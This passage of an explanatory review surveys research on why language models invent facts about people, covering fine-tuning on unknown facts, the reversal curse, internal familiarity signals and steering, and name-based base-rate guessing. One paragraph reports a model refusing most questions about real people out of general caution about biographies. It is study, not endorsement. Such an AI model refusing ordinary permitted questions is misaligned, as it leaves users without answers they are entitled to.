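The researchers then fine-tuned the model on data sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, so they did little harm if training stopped early. With longer training, the model learned the unknown facts and began to get other questions wrong. The relationship between learned facts and test accuracy was close to linear. Learning a data set of only unknown facts would lower accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and learning one of only known facts would raise it by about 7.

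In the most extreme case, the researchers trained the model only on unknown facts until it had learned them all. Its accuracy on the questions it had originally answered most reliably was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when they stopped training early.

Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented most of the damage. The table shows results for training data in which half the questions were unknown. The shares of all test questions are calculated from the published accuracy and response rates.

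| Training answer for unknown facts | Length of training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The true answer | Full | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | Full | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The model trained to say "I don't know" gave far fewer wrong answers but also somewhat fewer correct ones. Teaching it the true answers, by contrast, made it wrong more often about other things.

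Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model was learning a general tendency to answer without having the relevant facts, because they found that the damage spread to types of question absent from the fine-tuning data. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, confirmed the effect in newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, but proposed a different main cause. In the smallest model, accuracy on facts it had learned before fine-tuning fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. Accuracy did not fall when the fine-tuning data contained only facts the model had already learned.

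To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries made-up places belonged to. Some places had names spliced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes. After the model was taught 10,000 new facts, its accuracy on real places dropped by 10.3 points with the spliced names and 2.1 points with the codes. With a million facts, the drop was 39 points for the names and at most 4 for the codes. If the cause were a general habit of guessing, the drops should have been similar, because the number of unfamiliar facts was the same. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with old ones when the model represents their subjects in similar ways.

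The experiment covered only places, but interference is likely for people too, since different people share first names and surnames. Interference may explain part of the collapse that Zucchet and colleagues observed. Their program built all names from the same lists of 900 first and middle names and 1,000 surnames, so the new people's names closely resembled the original people's.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that most of the forgetting is avoidable. They penalised the model during fine-tuning when its output probabilities moved away from those of an earlier copy of itself. Accuracy on old facts then fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. On Alpaca, a data set for training assistants, the same method reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a simpler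 remedy, which is to add a few known facts late in training.

### Facts learned in only one direction

Even when a model has learned and kept a fact, it may be able to recall it only if the question follows a certain order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some statements put the name first and others the description, with 30 paraphrases of each. The model was then given one half of a statement and had to supply the other.

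| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

If a person's name had come before their description in training, and the question gave the description, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the data. Training had raised the probability of the description given the name but had not changed the probability of the name given the description. "[Name] is [description]" and "[description] is [name]" are logically equivalent, and models could infer the second from the first when the first was in the prompt.

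Berglund and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry with real people. GPT-4 named the parents of celebrities 79% of the time, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. It named the celebrity child when given the parent only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

This second result is weaker evidence because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data and suspected that OpenAI had trained the model to withhold information about individuals. But Llama-1 base models, which had received no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

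Later work confirmed that word order in the training data is largely responsible. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that the gap almost disappeared when a model was trained on facts in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, had produced the second order automatically by training on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) also reports overcoming the problem by changing the training data.

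In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) used the invented celebrities to test Gemma 3, a newer Google model with 4 billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy in the reverse order was again close to 0%. It rose to 45% when the model had to fill in hidden parts of each statement during training, but returned to 0% if the name was never hidden. Measurements inside the model suggested that it stored the two directions as separate facts.

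A model can answer wrongly even when it has stored the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that the leading models stored nearly all the facts in their test but still often failed to recall them. Many errors that had looked like missing knowledge were recall failures, and models could recover a substantial share of the facts by reasoning before they answered.

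## What happens inside a model when it recognises a name

A model may lack a fact about someone, or may fail to recall one it has stored. In either case it can avoid a false statement by declining to answer. Experiments on models' internals suggest that whether it declines depends partly on *entity recognition*, an internal signal that a name is familiar. Researchers can measure this signal before the model starts its answer. Recognising a name and recalling a fact about the person are different computations, and a model is prone to inventing an answer when it recognises the name but can't recall the fact.

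### Finding a direction and testing it

As a model processes a prompt, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer of the network adds to those numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 numbers and passes through 26 layers. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Many properties of a text seem to correspond to *directions* in this space, so the further a point lies along an "unfamiliar name" direction, the stronger the signal that the name is unfamiliar.

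Suppose the model's state has only two numbers, (3, 1), and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1. The strength of the signal is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Adding five times the direction gives (6, 5) and raises the signal to 7.6. Subtracting 2.6 times the direction from the original state gives (1.44, −1.08) and a signal of 0. Researchers call such changes *steering* when they make them while the model is running.

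The simplest way to find a direction is to run the model on many familiar and unfamiliar names, average the states in each group and subtract one average from the other. Researchers can also train a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rebuilds each state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They can then search the dictionary for directions active on only one kind of name.

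A direction can track familiarity perfectly without affecting the answer, so steering is needed to test whether it has an effect. If strengthening the direction makes the model refuse more often, and random directions of the same size don't, the direction can influence refusals. It is harder to show that the model relies on that direction when nobody intervenes.

### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

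*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which later work builds on, tested Gemma 2 on the attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. The researchers counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they left out the cases in between. They then looked for dictionary directions that separated known from unknown entities for all four types.

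The directions that best separated real names from misspelt or invented ones were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "LeBron James", and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and on "Wilson Brown", a player who does not exist. The same two directions separated real films and songs from altered titles such as "20 Angry Men", so the signal is not specific to people.

The researchers next asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown entities. It normally refused some of them. When they strengthened the "unknown" direction, it refused almost all of them, and even refused a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously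 declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues found these directions with an autoencoder trained on the base model, but the directions also affected whether the chat model refused to answer. The researchers suggest that post-training repurposed an existing signal.

The signal also affects recall. Attention heads move information between tokens. In Gemma 2, early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads extract an attribute from there and carry it to the place where the answer begins. The later heads drew more on the name when it was known. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made them draw less even on known names, so the model had less access to the person's attributes.

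*Contrastive Projection* (2026) examined what Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, retrieves when it reads a name. Late in the computation, the names of famous scientists brought up specific associations, such as alternating current for Tesla and radioactivity for Curie. Invented names like "Halvard Kessler" brought up only fragments of names.

### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, gets from reading a name to refusing to answer. They approximated parts of the model with 30 million *features*, each of which tends to be active for a particular concept, and traced which features strengthened or inhibited others.

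Haiku did not recognise Michael Batkin, one of the test names. Given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball", much as a base model would. When asked the same thing as a question in the chat format, it apologised and said it could not find a record of him.

Features related to sport made the assistant more likely to name a sport, but "can't answer" features had a stronger effect and led it to apologise. The "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active in any conversation with the assistant, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names make declining more likely still. With Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers become active and inhibit the refusal, so the model can answer "Basketball".

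The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly.

| Question about | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" features | A seemingly random sport, sometimes chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes an uncertain reply, such as "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Strengthen "unknown name" features | No refusal |
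| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Suppress "known answer" features | A refusal, if the suppression is strong enough |

The third result did not fit the account, which predicted a refusal. The other interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

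The Karpathy case is the most informative about ordinary errors because the model made the mistake without intervention. When the researchers asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it declined to answer. Karpathy's name had activated several of the "known" features, though more weakly than Jordan's, and these inhibited the refusal. The model then gave a title that suited his field.

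Anthropic's plain-language summary of its research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes invented answers of this kind as misfires of the "known answer" circuit. The circuit responds largely to the person's name, even though the user is asking for a particular fact about them. If this account is right, the model would decline to answer questions about many obscure people and answer correctly about many famous ones. It would be most likely to invent facts about people in between, whose names appear in the training text much more often than the fact in question.

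### Steering refusals about Polish athletes

Newer models show the same link between familiarity and refusal. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked Gemma-4-12B, a later Google model, to say in one sentence who each athlete was, using the names of 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented Polish athletes. Brzezinka found a familiarity direction in layer 30 by subtracting the model's average state for unfamiliar athletes from its average state for well-known ones.

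| Athletes | Refusals without steering | Steered towards "unfamiliar" | Steered towards "familiar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| Obscure but real | 81% | not reported | 0% |
| Invented | 64% | not reported | 0% |

When steered towards "familiar", the model wrote fluent biographies of people who did not exist. Steering it by the same amount in random directions never caused a refusal. At the strengths where the original steering made the model refuse every question about well-known athletes, random steering garbled every answer. The refusals were therefore not just a side effect of disturbing the model.

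Refusal also had its own direction, in layer 44. Weakening it cut refusals about unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%, but strengthening it had no effect for well-known ones. In a broader test, Gemma-4-12B refused 52–64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. Some of its refusals therefore seem to reflect a general caution about biographies rather than a lack of knowledge.

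The largest tested models of three other families, Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3, never refused in 1,600 answers each, although their internal states still separated real names from invented ones well. A familiarity signal prevents false statements only if post-training has taught the model to use it when deciding whether to answer, and that had apparently not happened in these models.

The steering experiment covered one model and one profession, and Brzezinka tested the direction on the same athletes used to build it. In a separate check on the model's internal states, a direction built from some athletes distinguished well-known from unfamiliar ones among the rest nearly as well, but this check did not test steering. Brzezinka also steered the model at every token of the answer, a much larger intervention than including a familiar name in a prompt.

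### Whether models use the signal

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) examined whether the directions from the 2024 experiments on Gemma 2 matter under normal conditions. Che and Li first repeated the steering, which raised abstention on questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. But the steering pushed the "unknown" signal far beyond any value it reached without intervention. When they set the signal to a high but natural value at the end of the name, abstention changed by only 1.5 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

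Copying the signal's value from questions about unknown entities into matching questions about known ones reproduced only 12% of the normal difference in abstention, again too little to distinguish from no effect. The 2024 experiments therefore showed that the direction can control refusals, but not that the model normally relies on it.

Another of their tests separates recognition from recall. The model's accuracy on questions about things was 11.2 points higher when the prompt used a common name than when it used a rare one, such as "BFP4F" for the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*. Che and Li could recover almost all of that difference by copying the model's whole internal state at the end of the common name into the prompt with the rare one. Copying only the "known" signal changed accuracy by −0.2 points, so making a name look familiar did not supply the facts.

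Familiarity may also be spread over several directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, setting a broader direction to its "unknown" value reproduced 89% of the normal difference in abstention, but removing the direction eliminated only 7% of it, perhaps because other parts of the model carried the same information. In Gemma 2, the figures were 27% and 61%.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in Gemma 2 2B. From the fifth layer on, a simple classifier could perfectly separate real entities from invented ones. But the directions that detected invented entities were nearly perpendicular to the one that produced refusals. Steering the model along a detection direction built from average differences even made it invent more.

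This seems to conflict with the results for Polish athletes, where a direction built in a similar way controlled refusals completely. The experiments used different models, languages and subject matter. Galeone and colleagues asked mostly about invented places and events, such as the capital of "Norlandia". Neither result safely extends to language models in general.

A model can also have the information it needs to decline and still answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the score of the leading first token for an answer with that of the leading first token for a refusal, just before the model wrote anything. Across ten models, this comparison distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions much better than chance, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

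The researchers traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components in earlier layers gradually pushed the model towards answering, and later ones pushed it towards abstaining, often too weakly. Amplifying the answering components tenfold nearly eliminated mistaken refusals, but amplifying the abstention components even a thousandfold hardly reduced mistaken answers.

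In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, refusal seems to be the default. Both accounts may be right, since they concern different models and kinds of question. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that had no definite answer or prompts that left out information, so their results do not directly describe what happens with an unfamiliar name.

### Familiar names with unreliable facts

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) separates familiarity from accuracy most clearly. It tested four Polish Bielik models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters and measured how concentrated each model's activity was at the end of the prompt. One of its two measures squares each neuron's share of the total squared activity and adds up the results. The sum is 1 if a single neuron is active and 0.01 if 100 neurons are equally active.

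The table shows how well the better of the two measures separated well-known athletes from invented ones, and how often the models were right about the well-known ones. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen well-known name gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model counts as right about an athlete only if all five sampled answers were correct.

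| Parameters | Familiarity (AUROC) | Correct, strict grading | Correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Familiarity could be detected almost perfectly even in the smallest model, while accuracy rose steeply with model size. The strict grading somewhat exaggerates the errors because it could fail answers just for hitting the length limit, but the lenient grading shows the same trend. Small models typically identified the athlete and then added false achievements, such as a world championship title that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The four models refused only twice in 2,520 answers about well-known, obscure and invented athletes.

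The familiarity measures did not predict well which answers about well-known athletes were right. Classifiers trained to predict this did better in some cases, with an AUROC of up to 0.93, but their results varied widely between models and grading thresholds.

Part of the signal probably comes from the form of the names and not from unfamiliarity, because invented names may contain unusual combinations of tokens. Brzezinka found that the activity measures separated obscure from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.70–0.82, although both groups should have been about equally unfamiliar. But invented spellings can't explain the whole signal, since the measures also separated well-known from obscure real athletes at 0.97–1.00. The number of tokens in a name separated well-known from invented athletes at only 0.61–0.68.

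Familiarity is also a matter of degree. For its later dataset, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* ranked 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities by their Wikipedia page views. In the largest Bielik model, familiarity tended to rise with page views, and the share of correct answers rose from 6% in the least-viewed tenth to 68% in the most-viewed. Further training on Polish text strengthened the link between familiarity and page views in two other models. Exposure to a name therefore seems to increase both familiarity and knowledge, so familiarity is often a useful guide to what a model knows, although it does not guarantee that the model knows any particular fact.

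Recall can also fail at a later step. *Before the Word* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models answered questions that require an unstated intermediate entity, such as the singer in "Who is the mother of the singer of this song?" The models identified this entity in early layers but began the second step late. Copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one left more layers for the second step and corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

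Current models still show false familiarity. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14–20% of invented names. They also matched slightly misspelt names to the intended public figures. That helps with typing errors, but a model could confuse two people if the misspelling is someone else's real name. These results come from the models' answers, not their internal states, and a claim of recognition is weak evidence of knowledge. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) therefore counts a person as recognised only if the model states a specific true fact about them.

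### Which attributes a model invents

The type of question also affects whether a model answers about an unfamiliar subject. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, studied relations that link a subject to an object, such as a landmark to its country or a person to their father. A relation is highly *linear* if one simple formula turns the model's internal representation of any subject into a good approximation of the corresponding object:

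ô = Ws + b

Here s is the subject's representation, ô is the predicted representation of the object, and W and b are the same for every subject in the relation. The researchers fitted the formula on some pairs and tested it on others. Cosine similarity measures how closely two representations point in the same direction, and the linearity score is the improvement in cosine similarity to the true object's representation from using ô instead of s. In the published examples, a landmark's country scored 0.94 and a star's constellation 0.92, but a person's father scored 0.69 and a company's chief executive 0.62.

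The researchers then asked four models 200 questions about each of 15 relations. The subjects were invented, so the right response was to decline. The more linear the relation, the more often the models made up an answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. Linearity accounted for roughly 34% to 71% of the variation between relations.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a general formula produces a plausible object even for a subject that does not exist. For example, one model placed the invented "Tedoso Hall" in the United States. If no such formula exists, the model has no ready candidate and may be more likely to decline. But it does not always decline, and one model named "Golan Vekstein" as the head of an invented company.

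Linearity also predicted the kind of error models made about real subjects. Their wrong answers were more often real things of the right type, such as the wrong country, when the relation was highly linear, and more often made-up names when it was less linear. One model answered that the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin was "Salomon Menuhin", although no publicly known person has that name. The answer is still likely, because fathers and sons usually share a surname.

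When the models did answer questions about real subjects, they were right more often if the relation was highly linear. The regularity that helps a model learn true facts may therefore also help it invent false ones. The evidence is only a correlation across 15 relations. Highly linear relations may also have fewer possible answers, which would make guessing easier, and the researchers could not fully separate the two explanations with their controls. Changing the representations while a model answers would test this more directly.

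## When a group pattern replaces the individual

A pattern can be true of a group and still lead to a false statement about one of its members. If most people in an occupation are women, a sentence that calls one of the men "she" is probable given the occupation, but false. Guesses based on group patterns are right far more often than invented birthdays, but their errors tend to fall repeatedly on people who are unusual for their group.

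### An occupation that is 90% women

Suppose a model has to state the gender of 900 women and 100 men, and knows only that they work in an occupation that is 90% women. It could answer at random, saying "woman" 90% of the time, and would then be wrong about roughly 10% of the women and 90% of the men. Or it could give the likelier answer, "woman", every time.

| Method | Women given the wrong gender | Men given the wrong gender | Total wrong |
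|---|---|---|---|
| Draw in proportion | 90 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 18% |
| Always answer "woman" | 0 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 10% |

For a majority share p, drawing answers in proportion to the group's shares is wrong 2p(1 − p) of the time, and always choosing the majority is wrong 1 − p of the time. The second error rate is lower whenever p is between one half and 1, so a developer who looks only at overall accuracy will prefer always choosing the majority. But every error then falls on the men, who are the minority, and asking again doesn't help them because the answer never changes. Drawing in proportion gets the group's totals right, although it assigns the wrong gender to 180 people.

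Real names similarly limit how accurately a program can guess gender. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) studied 10,000 Chinese given names in Latin letters, using records of how many men and women have each name. A program that always chose a name's majority gender would be right about 79.7% of the time. The sample deliberately included many ambiguous names, so this figure does not describe Chinese people in general. For the most ambiguous names, the limit was 55.5%, and a program could exceed it only with information about the person beyond the name.

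### A model's base rate can differ from the real one

The example assumed that the model had the right percentage. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, checked this with OLMo 3, a model whose developer publishes its training data and intermediate versions. They asked it for 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations, without stating the workers' gender. The stories contained a higher share of women than US labour statistics show in all but the most male-dominated occupations.

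Each stage of post-training raised the odds that a worker was a woman. After the last stage, the odds were 3.14 times those in the base model, which would turn a share of 50% into about 76%. The data for the first stage contained only 7.7% more female than male words, too few to explain the change. The researchers chose some of the occupations because they were mostly male jobs that the base model treated as female, so the average skew may not be typical. But the base model also overstated the share of women in nearly all of the 84 occupations they chose from.

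The workers were fictional, so no single story was false, but the same tendency would produce errors about real people. The direction of those errors may depend on the task. According to *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), models reproduce a country's gender patterns when asked about them, but favour men when they generate media in local languages.

A model can also follow a group pattern when the text contradicts it. In German, articles and nouns often show which pronoun should follow, but *GRUFF* (2026) reports that models sometimes use the pronoun they associate with the occupation instead.

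### Associations that override the deciding clue

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, studied a similar conflict in Scientist QA, a test about real people. They searched the Wikipedia profiles of 9,090 scientists for pairs with very similar occupations, fields, awards and education. For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a description that fitted both scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them.

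One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and only Witten fits.

The researchers asked four models 2,925 such questions, testing each model in two settings without web search. In separate conversations, they asked two yes-or-no questions about the deciding fact, such as whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. As a control, they repeated the main test with both scientists' profiles in the prompt.

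| Model and setting | Wrong, names only | Wrong, names only, when both separate answers were right | Wrong, profiles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 23.9% | 19.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 6.2% | 2.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low effort | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
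| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 3.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low effort | 11.8% | 7.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 10.3% | 6.2% | 0% |

All the models did better than chance, which would give an error rate of 50%. Gemini's low error rates are hard to compare with the other models' because Gemini helped write the questions.

Missing knowledge explains only some of the errors. In 61% of the cases where Claude chose the wrong scientist at low effort, it had answered both separate questions correctly. That share probably overstates what it knew, since a model guessing on two yes-or-no questions gets both right a quarter of the time. But the errors almost disappeared when the profiles were in the prompt, so the models could compare two people well when given the facts.

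Hu and colleagues propose that a strong association between a person and an institution, award, role or field can override the deciding clue. The words "Nobel Prize in Physics" may make "Einstein" more probable even when "never received" comes before them. Every model got the same ten questions wrong in both settings. Five of these depended on where someone had studied or worked, and three on an award. The correct answer to one award question was Jennifer Doudna, but the models chose Frances Arnold.

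A simple preference for famous people does not explain the errors. The researchers measured fame by the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, yet the models had lower error rates on those questions in all eight settings. GPT-5.2 at high effort, for example, got 8.2% of them wrong, compared with 13.5% of the others. Models may be more likely to know the fact that rules out a famous person.

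Hu and colleagues could only infer the explanation by association from the models' answers, because they could not see the training data to count how often each person and attribute occurred together.

### Countries and birthplaces of philosophers

Some attributes are much easier to guess than others, which makes it hard to tell how much a model knows about a person. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) asked gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for details of philosophers born between 1800 and 1850 and told it to leave a field empty if it did not know the answer. He then compared 1,527 records with the database Wikidata.

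The scores in the table combine two measures. *Precision* (P) is the share of the model's values that match the database, and *recall* (R) is the share of the database's values that the model found. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high.

| Field | Values given | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of citizenship | 1,204 | 58.5% | 58.8% | 0.586 |
| Date of birth | 1,085 | 25.8% | 18.3% | 0.214 |
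| Place of birth | 1,134 | 14.4% | 12.9% | 0.136 |
| Influenced by | 424 | 9.2% | 11.7% | 0.103 |

The model gave almost as many birthplaces as citizenships, but its birthplaces were right only about a quarter as often. It therefore seldom used the option to leave the field empty when it was likely to be wrong.

Boudourides points out that the model did better on attributes with few possible values. Suppose 70% of philosophers with a certain kind of name are German and 5% were born in Berlin. A model that had never encountered any of them could answer "Germany" and "Berlin" every time and be right about 70% of the citizenships and 5% of the birthplaces.

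Guessing is unlikely to explain all the results. Exact birth dates are harder to guess than birthplaces, yet the model scored 0.150 on dates and 0.135 on places under the strictest matching rule, so it must have memorised some of the dates. It may also have memorised more citizenships than birthplaces, since short descriptions of philosophers often begin with their nationality.

Boudourides did not measure how accurate guesses from the name alone would be, so the test cannot separate guessing from memory. The same problem affects any accuracy score for named people that includes easily guessed attributes. A better test would use philosophers whose citizenship differs from what their names suggest.

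The database also has gaps. It listed no influences for the German philosopher Kuno Fischer, so the model's answers "Hegel" and "Kant" counted as errors, although they may be true. The test used one model and one answer per philosopher, and its figures may not apply to larger models.

### What models assume from a name

Language models can guess people's race from their names quite accurately. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, compared models' guesses with the race that voters in Florida and North Carolina had reported. A standard method based on surnames and neighbourhoods was right 68.2% of the time. The models were right up to 84.7% of the time, which still leaves about one voter in seven with the wrong label.

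A method can become better at guessing and still make the larger mistakes. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) presents a method for predicting nationality that reduced confusion between countries in the same region, but most of its remaining errors put people in the wrong region.

Models also draw on names when nobody has asked them to guess. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) began each prompt with "My name is" and one of 900 popular first names from 30 countries, then asked a general question about food, clothing or traditions. They counted how often the answers favoured one culture and subtracted how often this happened without a name. Japanese and Korean names had especially strong effects. Most answers showed no such assumption. About 7% favoured one culture when the name came from a single country, and 4% did when several countries shared the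 name.

The researchers also asked the models to list the countries a name might come from and then choose one. For 92.5% of the Canadian names, the models included Canada in the list but chose another country, often the United States. The figure was 55% for British names and 20% for Italian ones.

Base rates can explain the Canadian result. The United States has more than eight times as many people as Canada, so if "Mark" is equally common in both, "American" is right for almost nine in ten Marks across the two countries and wrong for every Canadian one. But the models also assigned many Mexican names to Spain, which has far fewer people than Mexico. They may have responded as if asked where the name originated, or Spain may be more closely linked to these names in their training text.

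A similar default appears in guesses about where users live. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) had a model infer the countries of 1,057 people from their activity logs. In 124 cases it named a country that none of the participants came from, and 113 of those answers were the United States or the United Kingdom. The model's guesses about gender relied heavily on traditional stereotypes, although many of the guesses were right.

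Names can also affect how a model judges a text. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) collected about 4 million responses from 19 models to pairs of short texts that were identical except for the name, and found that the models' judgements reflected racial stereotypes. Such pairs isolate the effect of the name, but a model can learn about someone's background in other ways. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) warns that tests using other cues can give different results.

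### Simulated members of a group

Some researchers and companies ask models to answer surveys as members of a group, which requires the model to produce a whole point of view from a label. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared such answers from four 2023 models, including GPT-4, with those of 3,200 people in the United States. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability.

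For each group, the researchers collected answers from members and from outsiders who imitated a member. They compared both sets with the models' answers about what life is like for the group, using six measures of similarity for each of the four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see crowds at the border. The effect did not appear in tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive.

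Wang and colleagues trace this to the training text. People rarely state their identity when they write about other subjects, so a phrase such as "a person with impaired vision" often comes from someone writing about the group. In line with this explanation, the models' answers for Black men and women were often closer to those of real Black men and women when the prompt used a name such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of the identity label.

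The simulated answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted 100 answers to a question into five categories, GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers typically fell into only three. Raising the randomness of GPT-4's output made the text incoherent before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

Wang and colleagues attribute this flattening to training that rewards likely text, but that explanation is incomplete. Suppose 60% of a group hold one view and 40% another. A model that reproduces these shares has an average training loss of 0.67, while one that gives the majority view 99% of the time has a loss of 1.85. Pretraining therefore penalises a model for underrepresenting the minority view, provided the text shows which group each writer belongs to. Post-training may be a more important cause, and Wang and colleagues suggest it as the reason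 the GPT models' answers are especially uniform.

Later work found related problems. *A Tale of Two Identities* compared 1,512 personas from three models with descriptions written by people, and found that the models overemphasized race and overused culturally coded language. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* found that five open models and 193 people differed systematically in how they described stereotypes of 50 groups. These results do not rule out every use of simulation. Wang and colleagues accept it for some purposes, such as pilot studies or material that would distress participants, as long as it does not replace the people concerned.

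### When to guess, ask or leave it open

The main argument for using a base rate is that ignoring it causes more errors. If a form needs an answer and no other information is available, the more likely answer is the best guess. Pawar and colleagues acknowledge that some users also welcome a chatbot that adapts to their background, but object that a name is a poor guide to the background of migrants, their children and people from mixed families, so a chatbot may repeatedly make the same wrong assumption about them.

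Whether a model should guess or ask depends on how much harm a wrong guess does. Suppose asking the user a question does 1 unit of harm, in annoyance, and a wrong assumption does 5. If the assumption is true of 90% of users, guessing does 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units of harm on average, so it is better than asking. If a wrong assumption does 20 units of harm, guessing does 2 on average, and asking is better. The average doesn't show that all of the harm from guessing falls on the minority, at 20 units each.

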